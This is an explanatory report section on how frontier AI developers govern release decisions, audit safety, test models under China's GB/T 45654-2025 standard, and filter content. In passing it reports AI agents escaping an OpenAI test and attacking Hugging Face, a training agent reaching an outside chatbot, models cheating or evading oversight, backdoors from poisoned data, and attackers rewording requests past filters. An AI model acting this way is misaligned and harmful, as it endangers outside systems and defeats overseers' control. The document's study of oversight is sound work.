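OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It is less clear about who decides. It says a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but that sentence doesn't name an approver. For more about release decisions, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

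Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. It says the missing parts include the duty to stop further development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the older one covers cases where the company does more than the law requires.

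Both accounts can be true. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under that law. If leadership ignored the advisory group's judgement on a threshold, it might therefore break OpenAI's own policy without breaking the law.

The power to change the rules matters too. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the newer framework. If a change is material, OpenAI presents it to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", a phrase that doesn't clearly give the committee a veto.

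### What OpenAI's board committee has done

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which has kept some control over the company since it restructured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in October 2025 after OpenAI made 20 concessions. As a result, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release.

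Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes trial testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that requests for more information had delayed other models, and he reported no pushback. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a web page because lying under oath is a crime. But this is still an insider's account, and without the models' names, outsiders cannot check how long the delays lasted or what changed during them.

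The committee's independence and resources are less convincing. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain:

- Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second by late October.
- Two new directors, who joined both boards, ran companies that were large enough OpenAI customers to appear on its website.
- The nonprofit had no publicly known staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants.

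A part-time committee without staff can reject a bad proposal that reaches it, but it will struggle to find problems that managers haven't noticed or reported. In June 2026, OpenAI responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents later attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone had told OpenAI's safety committee about the earlier failures. The committee's power to stop releases was of little use here, because the harm came from a test.

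### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The working-level team matters too, because committees rely on its reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

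The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular risks, but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together, but a single head of safety could combine the teams' findings. To judge whether this arrangement works, an outsider would need to know who compiles the Safeguards Report and whether that person can refuse to sign it.

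### Should executives be able to override the advisers?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Leaders facing a competitor's launch or an investor's deadline have a reason to reject inconvenient advice, and advisers who know this may soften their advice before giving it.

There is also a case for the override. Responsibility is clearer when one executive makes the final decision, because members of a committee can shift blame to each other. And since the group at OpenAI consists of company leaders, giving it a veto wouldn't make the decision independent. A compromise would keep the override but require the executive to send written reasons to the board committee immediately. An outsider could then ask for a yearly count of overrides, which would reveal no technical secrets.

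### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute compared these developers' published arrangements in late 2025, and the table shows them as they stood then. A company's current framework is a better starting point for judging it now.

| Developer | Who decided on a release | Who advised or monitored | Who oversaw the decision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Responsible scaling officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Covered the security programme |
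| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils approved the response to a dangerous capability | AGI Safety Council | The same councils | An example of a safeguard, not a formal requirement |
| Meta | A leadership team, members not named | Research and product teams, with a wider review group "as needed" | No separate body | None mentioned |
| xAI | Not defined | "Risk owners" | None identified | None mentioned |

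Anthropic had the clearest line of responsibility. Its responsible scaling officer ran the safety policy and made release decisions with the chief executive. Those decisions then went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer or to the board. Being able to report to the board is important because a complaint might concern the officer's own work.

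The officer also helped decide how much testing a model received. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the officer oversaw a decision that the model didn't need a comprehensive capability assessment because it wasn't "notably more capable" than its predecessors. Anthropic instead ran automated tests and compared the model with earlier ones. An outsider who asks only about the final approval would miss this kind of decision.

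Anthropic has since changed its policy. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with committing to third-party audits, but urges it to reverse version 3.0's retreat from its pause commitments. If the policy no longer requires a pause in a certain situation, an officer who wants one has to persuade the chief executive instead of pointing to a rule.

At Google DeepMind, any of several bodies might have approved a given plan. Future of Life Institute lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, joined by "and/or", so nobody outside could tell which one to hold responsible. The names come from version 2.0 of the company's framework, although version 3.0 was already in force. They are worth checking against the governance section in version 3.1.

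Meta's leadership team had the authority to approve a release, ask for more testing or stop it, but without the members' names, an outsider can't tell whether any of them was independent of the product. If all of them ran product or research divisions, the same people would have conducted Meta's safety review and its business review.

xAI gave its risk owners the job of reducing particular risks, without defining how it reached a release decision. The company also wrote that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That can be a reasonable judgement, since benchmarks are imperfect. But with no named decider and no oversight body, the sentence could justify almost any launch.

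### ByteDance's two new departments

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, created two departments in 2026 whose names suggest safety work. TechNode reported on one of them in August, a top-level department for "AI data and safety". It ranks alongside Seed, which builds the company's models, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The person in charge is Wang Yinglei, who previously managed livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok.

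This department reportedly began in 2023 as a team that handled data globally. Its work includes finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and checking quality. Removing harmful material from training data can make a model safer, but most of the department's work is what any developer needs to do to build a good model. Counting it as a safety committee because of its name would give ByteDance safety credit for ordinary data production.

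The second department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, is closer to what outsiders usually mean by a safety team. Seed set it up on October 13. Its head is Yan Lin, who reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), which relies on an internal email reported by the Chinese outlet The Paper. The existing Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team moved into the department.

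Its tasks include safety tests, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring, and it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) adds that the email promised more cooperation with outside researchers and third-party evaluators. It also repeats The Paper's description of Seed as the first frontier AI lab in China to create such a department. That may be true of the department's form, but other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, also have safety teams.

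郑 points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that ByteDance has not disclosed whether Seed's safety department can take part in release reviews, demand more tests or suspend a feature. 郑 adds that the company should next explain which models and products the safety tests cover, how outside testing enters the release process, and what happens to a launch after a bad result. The answers affect many people because ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 382 million active users in June 2026.

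Yan reports to Wu, who runs model development, so a warning can reach someone who can act on it quickly. But Wu is also responsible for getting models finished, and the published reporting line includes nobody outside Seed to whom Yan could appeal. In the three-lines model, Yan's department does first-line work when it trains models and second-line work when it tests them.

There is grade 2 evidence for the department's existence, head and reporting line. Its power over releases is unknown. The department is only two months old, so ByteDance may still be writing the rules.

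### Questions that separate authority from advice

Six questions help to show whether a safety body has authority. The table applies them to three of the bodies above.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's board committee | ByteDance's Seed department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | OpenAI leaders from several functions | Part-time nonprofit directors, with Kolter as chair | Yan Lin, the Responsible AI team and some Chat staff |
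| Whom does it report to? | OpenAI leadership | The nonprofit's board | Wu Yonghui, head of Seed |
| Can it delay a launch? | It can recommend a delay | Yes | Unknown |
| Who can override it? | OpenAI leadership | Unknown | Unknown |
| What has it refused? | Unknown | Two formal requests for delay, according to Kolter | Unknown |
| What staff and computing power does it have? | Unknown | No publicly known staff of its own | Unknown |

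The question about refusals is the most useful, because a company can easily give a committee the power to stop a release on paper, but using that power delays a launch and costs money. A good answer includes the date, the reason and what the company changed before it went ahead. It can leave out the model's name if that would reveal a secret product.

A committee that has never refused a proposal may still have power, because product teams may fix problems early when they expect a refusal. To judge whether it does, an assessor can check how many proposals it sent back for changes and how long it had to read the evidence. If it usually receives a long report the night before launch, its approval means little.

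Who sits on a safety committee matters most when a release decision is close. An outsider should ask how many members have bonuses that depend on launch dates, and whether a minority can send its objection to the board. The committee also needs computing power, because a reviewer who can't rerun a test has to accept the product team's result.

A company could give a safety committee a full veto and still keep most decisions away from it by narrowly defining which matters it covers. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" matters for its board committee.

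### The Deployment Safety Board

A committee also needs to know that a release is happening. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review OpenAI's major models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after users reported strange behaviour.

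Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them in advance. OpenAI responded to the newspaper's article with a general defence of its safety record.

According to *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nobody formally told the company's independent directors that Microsoft had skipped the review. They found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. Hagey also reports that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

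Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, this was a failure of operation, because the two companies had a rule requiring approval and at least one test went ahead without it. Microsoft's correction confirms these facts, while Hagey's account of the directors is based on reporting rather than a published record.

The episode also shows why an outsider should ask which kinds of user access a committee covers. The tests were small, took place in one country and ran in a partner's product, so staff could easily have thought they didn't count as a release. Similar gaps can appear today when a developer gives selected customers early access or lets its own staff use a model before launch.

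### The case for internal audit

An internal audit could find skipped reviews without relying on former employees to tell the press. The auditor would list every model version that reached users in the past year, including those in small tests and partners' products, and check that each had a safety recommendation and a signed decision, both dated before the launch. The auditor would report any missing or late records to the board.

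*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. They could check the model itself, for example whether its tests for dangerous abilities are valid. They could also check the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, including safety committees, release gates and overrides.

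Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance audits are cheaper, interfere less with development and stay valid for longer, because companies change their committees less often than their models. But they can't show that a model is safe, because a committee might follow every rule and still approve a dangerous one. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends.

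Internal audit is common in listed companies and banks. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks in AI mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as a model's hacking ability or a security certificate. They found little evidence that anyone was checking companies' governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the audits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also concerned security. The EU Code leaves signatories free to decide how to organise this kind of assurance.

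### Where internal audit falls short

One difficulty is that models come out more often than annual audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could arrive after three further releases. More frequent audits would be more useful, but they take time from the safety staff who need to test the next model. Reviewing governance once a year and checking individual releases as they happen would reduce the burden.

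Auditors also need sensitive information, such as logs, test results and code, to judge whether a control works, but each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having them work in a secure room that data can't leave. Some auditors may also lack the technical knowledge to challenge a researcher, particularly if the best specialists would rather build models.

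Management can also capture the auditors. An audit team that depends on executives for its budget, promotions and choice of subjects has good reasons to avoid examining a release decision that annoyed the chief executive. Jonas Schuett, in an earlier analysis cited by Gomez and colleagues, warned that genuine independence would be difficult in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The usual protection is for the board to appoint the head of audit and approve the audit plan. This works less well if the directors are close to the founder, or if the same people sit on both boards, as at OpenAI.

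Hiring an outside firm for the whole job can add independence, but it exposes more information, and the firm may want to keep the company as a client. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists.

Most internal audit reports stay private. If a developer writes only that internal audit has reviewed its AI governance, that statement is grade 1 evidence. A customer or investor can ask for the date and scope of the audit, how many releases were sampled, and how many of those lacked proper approval. The developer can provide all of this without revealing anything about how its models work.

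## Safety work before release: training data, model training and testing

A safety committee relies on evidence from other teams that start work months before it meets. Developers often call this earlier work safety-by-design, meaning they try to make the model itself safe instead of relying on protections around it. Staff vet the sources of training data, remove harmful material, write down how the model should behave, train it to behave that way, test it for dangerous abilities and then put it through a release gate. Each step should leave a record that an outsider can ask for.

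China regulates these steps in unusual detail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets minimum sizes and pass marks for much of the work. The standard isn't formally binding (the "T" stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended"), but regulators use it when they assess chatbots for filing, so a company that wants to launch one in China has little choice but to follow it. CSET, in its introduction to the standard, called it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and developers update their models quickly.

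### Choosing and cleaning the training data

The developer first chooses which websites, datasets and suppliers to use. Under the Chinese standard, staff must check a random sample from each source before and after collecting the data. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they can't use the source. That phrase covers 29 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

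The standard sets no minimum size for these samples, so a source that exceeds the 5% limit can pass by chance. If 10% of a website's pages are bad and an employee checks only 20 pages, there is a 39% chance that the employee finds at most one bad page and the site passes. An outsider should therefore ask how many items staff checked per source and how many sources they rejected.

The company must also have licences for open datasets, collection records for data it gathered itself, contracts and supporting evidence for data it bought, and users' authorisation if it trains on their conversations. An assessor who follows the standard examines at least 10% of the open datasets and purchase records, along with 1,000 self-collected items. For 100 more items, the assessor checks whether the owner had forbidden collection, for example through a website's instructions to crawlers. Developers are often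 reluctant to publish a list of sources because doing so helps competitors and invites copyright claims, but they could show the list to a regulator or a large customer in confidence.

Staff then filter the data they have collected, using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) and manual checks. People then review at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated tools check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The threshold for human review is probably lower because people catch problems that software misses.

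These checks can find common problems but are poor at finding planted ones. If an attacker hides 250 documents among a billion, a random sample of 4,000 has about a one-in-1,000 chance of including any. The standard therefore also requires developers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But China's compliance testing still lacked regular specialist tests for polluted data in September 2026, as Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre pointed out.

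Filtering can remove useful knowledge. A crude filter for sexual content can remove medical texts, and one for terrorism can remove works of history. The categories also reflect the aims of whoever chose them. China has a separate standard for training data, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, explains that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation. A developer that reports how much "harmful" data it removed should break the figure down by category and estimate how much harmless material was removed with it.

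### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, has measured the effect of one such choice. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is an open-weight model that anyone can run without a content filter, so the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

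| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is grade 4 evidence, but Moonshot ran the test itself, so the result would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it.

The removals had a modest effect. The new model gained about 48 percentage points over K3 and would have gained about 57 without them, so they offset roughly a sixth of the increase. Saying only that Moonshot "cut" the model's hacking skills could mislead readers, because the released model solves more than twice as many tasks as the previous one.

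Moonshot's stated aim, though, was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It succeeded on this test, since 81% is below DeepSeek's score and 90.5% would have been above it.

Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. So much ability may have remained because K3 had already learned a lot about security from its original data, and removing data later can't undo that. Finding software flaws also takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer that improves one will often improve the other.

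K3.1 Pro remained good at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider would need the unfiltered version's score on the same test to judge how much the removals reduced the model's usefulness to legitimate users.

Anyone who downloads the weights can still train the model on the missing material. The test covers only one kind of misuse, so it provides no evidence about biological weapons or fraud. A model that fails on the first attempt may also succeed on the tenth, and an attacker who has downloaded it can easily try that many times.

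### Writing down how the model should behave

A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how a model should respond, including what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority when a customer and a user disagree, and how it should handle uncertainty. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

Without a specification, the people who label training examples each apply their own judgement, and testers can't tell a mistake from an intended answer. A company that writes one has to settle awkward cases, such as how much a model should tell a novelist about poisons. If the company publishes it, critics can quote it when the model does the opposite, which is a reason to take a published specification more seriously than a list of principles.

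The Chinese standard has no single document of this kind, but its rules for labelling data serve some of the same purposes. A company must write separate rules for labels that teach the model skills and labels that teach it safety. Labellers need training and must pass an assessment, and the person who checks a label can't be the person who wrote it. A reviewer must approve every safety label, but only a sample from each batch of skill labels. The standard recommends that the safety rules cover all 31 of its risks, the 29 that apply to training data and two about inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The assessor treats full coverage as optional, so a company can leave out some of these risks and still pass its own assessment.

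The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer everything else. The company has to decide whether a difficult case counts as "obvious".

Training the model to follow the specification involves a trade-off, because a model that refuses too readily is less useful. The best record compares the same model before and after safety training, on both harmful and harmless requests. A published specification alone is only grade 2 evidence, because it shows only what the company wanted the model to do.

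An outsider should also ask whether the final test used questions that were not used in training. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require the developer to set aside some questions for the final test. A model could therefore learn to handle the questions in the bank and still fail when a user phrases the same request differently.

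### The scores that China requires

The standard tells developers to build a keyword library and three collections of test questions. The figures below are minimums.

| Collection | Size | Coverage | Updated | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 risks to "socialist core values"; 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | Weekly | No score |
| Risky questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers are free of all 31 risks |
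| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as China's political system, history and culture, gender or health | Monthly | The model refuses no more than 5% |

For the 90% result, people check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. The model has to reach 90% in both checks. For refusals, people test the model on at least 300 questions of each kind.

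A model that refused everything would pass one of the two refusal tests and fail the other, so a company can't deal with political risk by making its model refuse every question about China.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a content filter shouldn't help the model pass. If the developer is willing to share the result, it is especially useful to a customer who plans to run the model without the developer's filter.

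The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions. A company with a bank of 2,000 questions therefore chooses the subjects of the other 870, so two companies with the same score may have tested quite different things.

### What a 90% pass rate can and can't detect

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 8% of the questions in such a bank. Reviewers check 1,000 answers, and the model passes if no more than 100 are unsafe. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of

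C(1000, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(1000 − k)

for every k from 0 to 100, where k is the number of unsafe answers and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 1,000. On average there will be 80 unsafe answers, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. The limit of 100 is more than two standard deviations higher, so the model passes about 99% of the time. The same sum gives the results for other models:

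| True unsafe rate | Average number of unsafe answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 99% |
| 9% | 90 | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 11% | 110 | 17% |
| 12% | 120 | 3% |

The test is good at distinguishing a model with a true rate of 8% from one at 12%. It is less reliable if a company can repeat it. A model at 11% would usually fail a single attempt, but with five attempts on fresh samples it has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. Readers need to know how many attempts came before a pass to judge what it means.

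The developer wrote these questions to cause trouble, so an 8% rate on them doesn't mean that 8% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The more serious limitation is that every failure counts equally, so an insulting generalisation about people from one region affects the score as much as advice that could kill someone.

A model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The standard requires only 20 questions on endangering another person's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes only those 20, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that answers all ten dangerously loses one percentage point. The company should report results for each risk separately, with the number of questions used for each.

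Rare but severe harms may not appear in the test sample. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of producing no such answer.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

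If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a harmful answer. The result would still only apply to requests like those in the test, and attackers choose their requests deliberately and keep rewording them until one works.

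### Testing for dangerous abilities

For rare and severe harms, developers instead test whether the model can cause the harm at all, however it usually answers. China's list of 31 risks has no separate entry for biological weapons or cyberattacks, although broad entries such as endangering national security could cover them. American developers name these risks in their frameworks and set thresholds for them.

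The developer must set the threshold. At OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People can disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-protected", so the tests used to assign a rating matter as much as the definition.

Developers also choose how much effort to put into testing what a model can do. A model does better with good tools, more time and repeated attempts. If it has learned to refuse some requests, tests may miss abilities that a skilled attacker could bring out. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack took 29 hours, and if the testers had stopped it after a day, they would have recorded a failure. For each test, an outsider should ask about the time limit, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the testers used a version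 of the model that doesn't refuse.

This work is expensive because it takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. It can also be dangerous, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

The Safeguards Report and the Capabilities Report are the two internal records that would help an outsider most. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A regulator or a major customer could ask to read both reports in full.

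### Stage reviews and safety cases at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), two reviews separate the stages of research, use by staff and use by outsiders. Each review evaluates the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In the research stage, OpenAI can't yet count on the model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. Research can also involve larger set-ups than customers use, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI says worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training produces huge numbers of actions, which nobody reviews individually.

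A model must pass further tests before OpenAI's staff can use it in their ordinary work. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. In others, OpenAI replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch. At this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI treats as a major change in risk.

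Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and publishes a system card. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff review the alerts from the internal stage to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm to outside systems. It could rest on three smaller claims:

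- The model can't reach the internet.
- If it did, monitors would notice quickly.
- Staff could then stop it before it did much damage.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can look for the weakest claim. OpenAI's central control system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which supports the third claim, but that figure excludes the time before somebody gives the order. In September 2026, a configuration error let a training agent reach an outside chatbot. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. An assessor should therefore ask for the total time from the first bad action to the stop.

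OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour appears as models become more capable. People who have already decided to proceed can also turn a safety case into a persuasive document. One protection is to have someone outside the project write the best argument against the safety case.

OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. Its account of the reviews is grade 2 evidence. A completed review, with the confidential parts removed, would show much more about how strict the reviews are.

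OpenAI shows some signs of accepting delays and extra computing costs for the sake of safety. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing cost during development at 20%. In late September, Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had cancelled a model's release. Delays and cancellations are better evidence than a written procedure, particularly if the company explains which tests the model failed.

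### Signs of a weak gate

The easiest sign to check is whether testers finished before launch. Late testing is more serious than late documentation, because results that arrive after launch can't have influenced the decision to release the model. An outsider can compare the test dates with the date when the first users, including staff and selected customers, got access.

Updates need the same check. The Chinese standard requires a new safety assessment after every important update, but companies decide which updates are important. If a developer has released ten versions and has assessment records for two, it should be able to explain why the other eight didn't need assessing.

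A missing system card is another warning sign. The developer may have done the tests and kept the results private, but a company that regularly publishes the card after releasing the model is treating the card as publicity. Skipping full testing because a model resembles an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can be reasonable if the developer publishes the comparison.

Internal use is easier to overlook, because outsiders rarely know that it has begun. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

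OpenAI deserves credit for starting with limited use and stopping when problems appeared, but the episode also shows that passing the existing tests did not make internal use safe. The rules that carry a legal penalty are weaker on internal use. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies its risk process to externally released models, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Customers should ask any developer when staff first used a model and which tests it had passed by then.

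Developers can also move a threshold once a model reaches it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may, on certain conditions, adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could argue that holding back achieves little once a similar model is available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence other developers' standards.

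Changing a threshold can be legitimate, because early definitions were often vague and some needed correcting. It is more suspicious if the company loosened a rule after seeing the results, or had never written a rule it needed, as with OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models. An assessor should compare the framework in force when testing began with the one in force at launch, and ask the company to explain every requirement that became easier to meet.

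## Content filtering while the model is in use

After a model passes its release gate, users will still send it requests that nobody tested, so developers run content filters around it. Because a filter is a separate system, its developer can change it without retraining the model, and outsiders can see some of its decisions. This makes filtering one of the easier controls to check, although the numbers developers advertise for it are easy to misread.

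### One request's path through the filters

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how much paracetamol it takes to damage the liver. The question is reasonable, but someone planning self-harm could send the same words. Many platforms merge filtering layers or leave some out, but one with all the common layers would handle the question as follows.

Software first compares the text with a list of banned words and phrases, such as the keyword library that China's standard requires. This check takes almost no time or money. It catches crude requests and known slogans, but it misses anything phrased differently and can't distinguish a student's message from one written by a person in danger.

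An input classifier, which is a small AI model, then reads the whole request and scores it for each kind of harm, so it can catch a dangerous request that contains no banned word. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip they are designing for such small models. Their figures imply that classifying a request takes up to about 40 milliseconds on a current NVIDIA processor, which few users would notice. Computing power is a bigger problem than delay, because the classifier has to read everything users send. OpenAI saves money by first using a fast classifier that only checks whether the topic is sensitive, such as biology, and running a more expensive one when it is.

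If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse because of its safety training. This adds no separate delay or running cost, and it can catch requests that fall outside the classifier's categories.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. It might allow a general explanation of liver damage but stop an answer that turned into advice on self-harm. The developer has to choose between checking the complete answer, which makes the user wait, and checking it as it appears, which may let the user see part of a harmful answer before it stops. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, tells customers to discard any partial answer that arrives before a block.

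Human reviewers look at a sample of flagged conversations, along with appeals and the most serious cases. They understand context better than a classifier, but they take minutes or days and cost far more per conversation. They can also check the automated judgements. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this for tests before release, where models grade the answers and people check the grading. Some developers, such as MiniMax, outsource moderation.

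The developer can also warn, restrict or ban an account. This lets it act on patterns that no single message reveals, such as a user sending 40 versions of a refused question. But these measures come too late to stop the first harmful answer. A mistaken ban also harms an innocent user much more than a mistaken refusal does, so the nursing student should not lose an account over one question.

Finally, the platform logs what happened, and the developer uses corrected mistakes to train the next version of the filter. Logs are also the main way to discover attacks that every other layer missed. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data from these two models for 30 days, to find new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. The drawback is that the company then has to protect a store of private conversations.

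When a filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system can continue the conversation by passing the request to a less capable Claude model, which the company calls a fallback. The student would probably still get an answer, and the weaker model would be less useful to someone with bad intentions.

### How developers set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold score at which the filter acts. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, because some harmful and harmless requests look the same.

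One way to compare filters is to count how many attacks each one misses at the same refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for several Anthropic classifiers, setting their thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

Anthropic's filter for hacking requests has what the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only other harmless material. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

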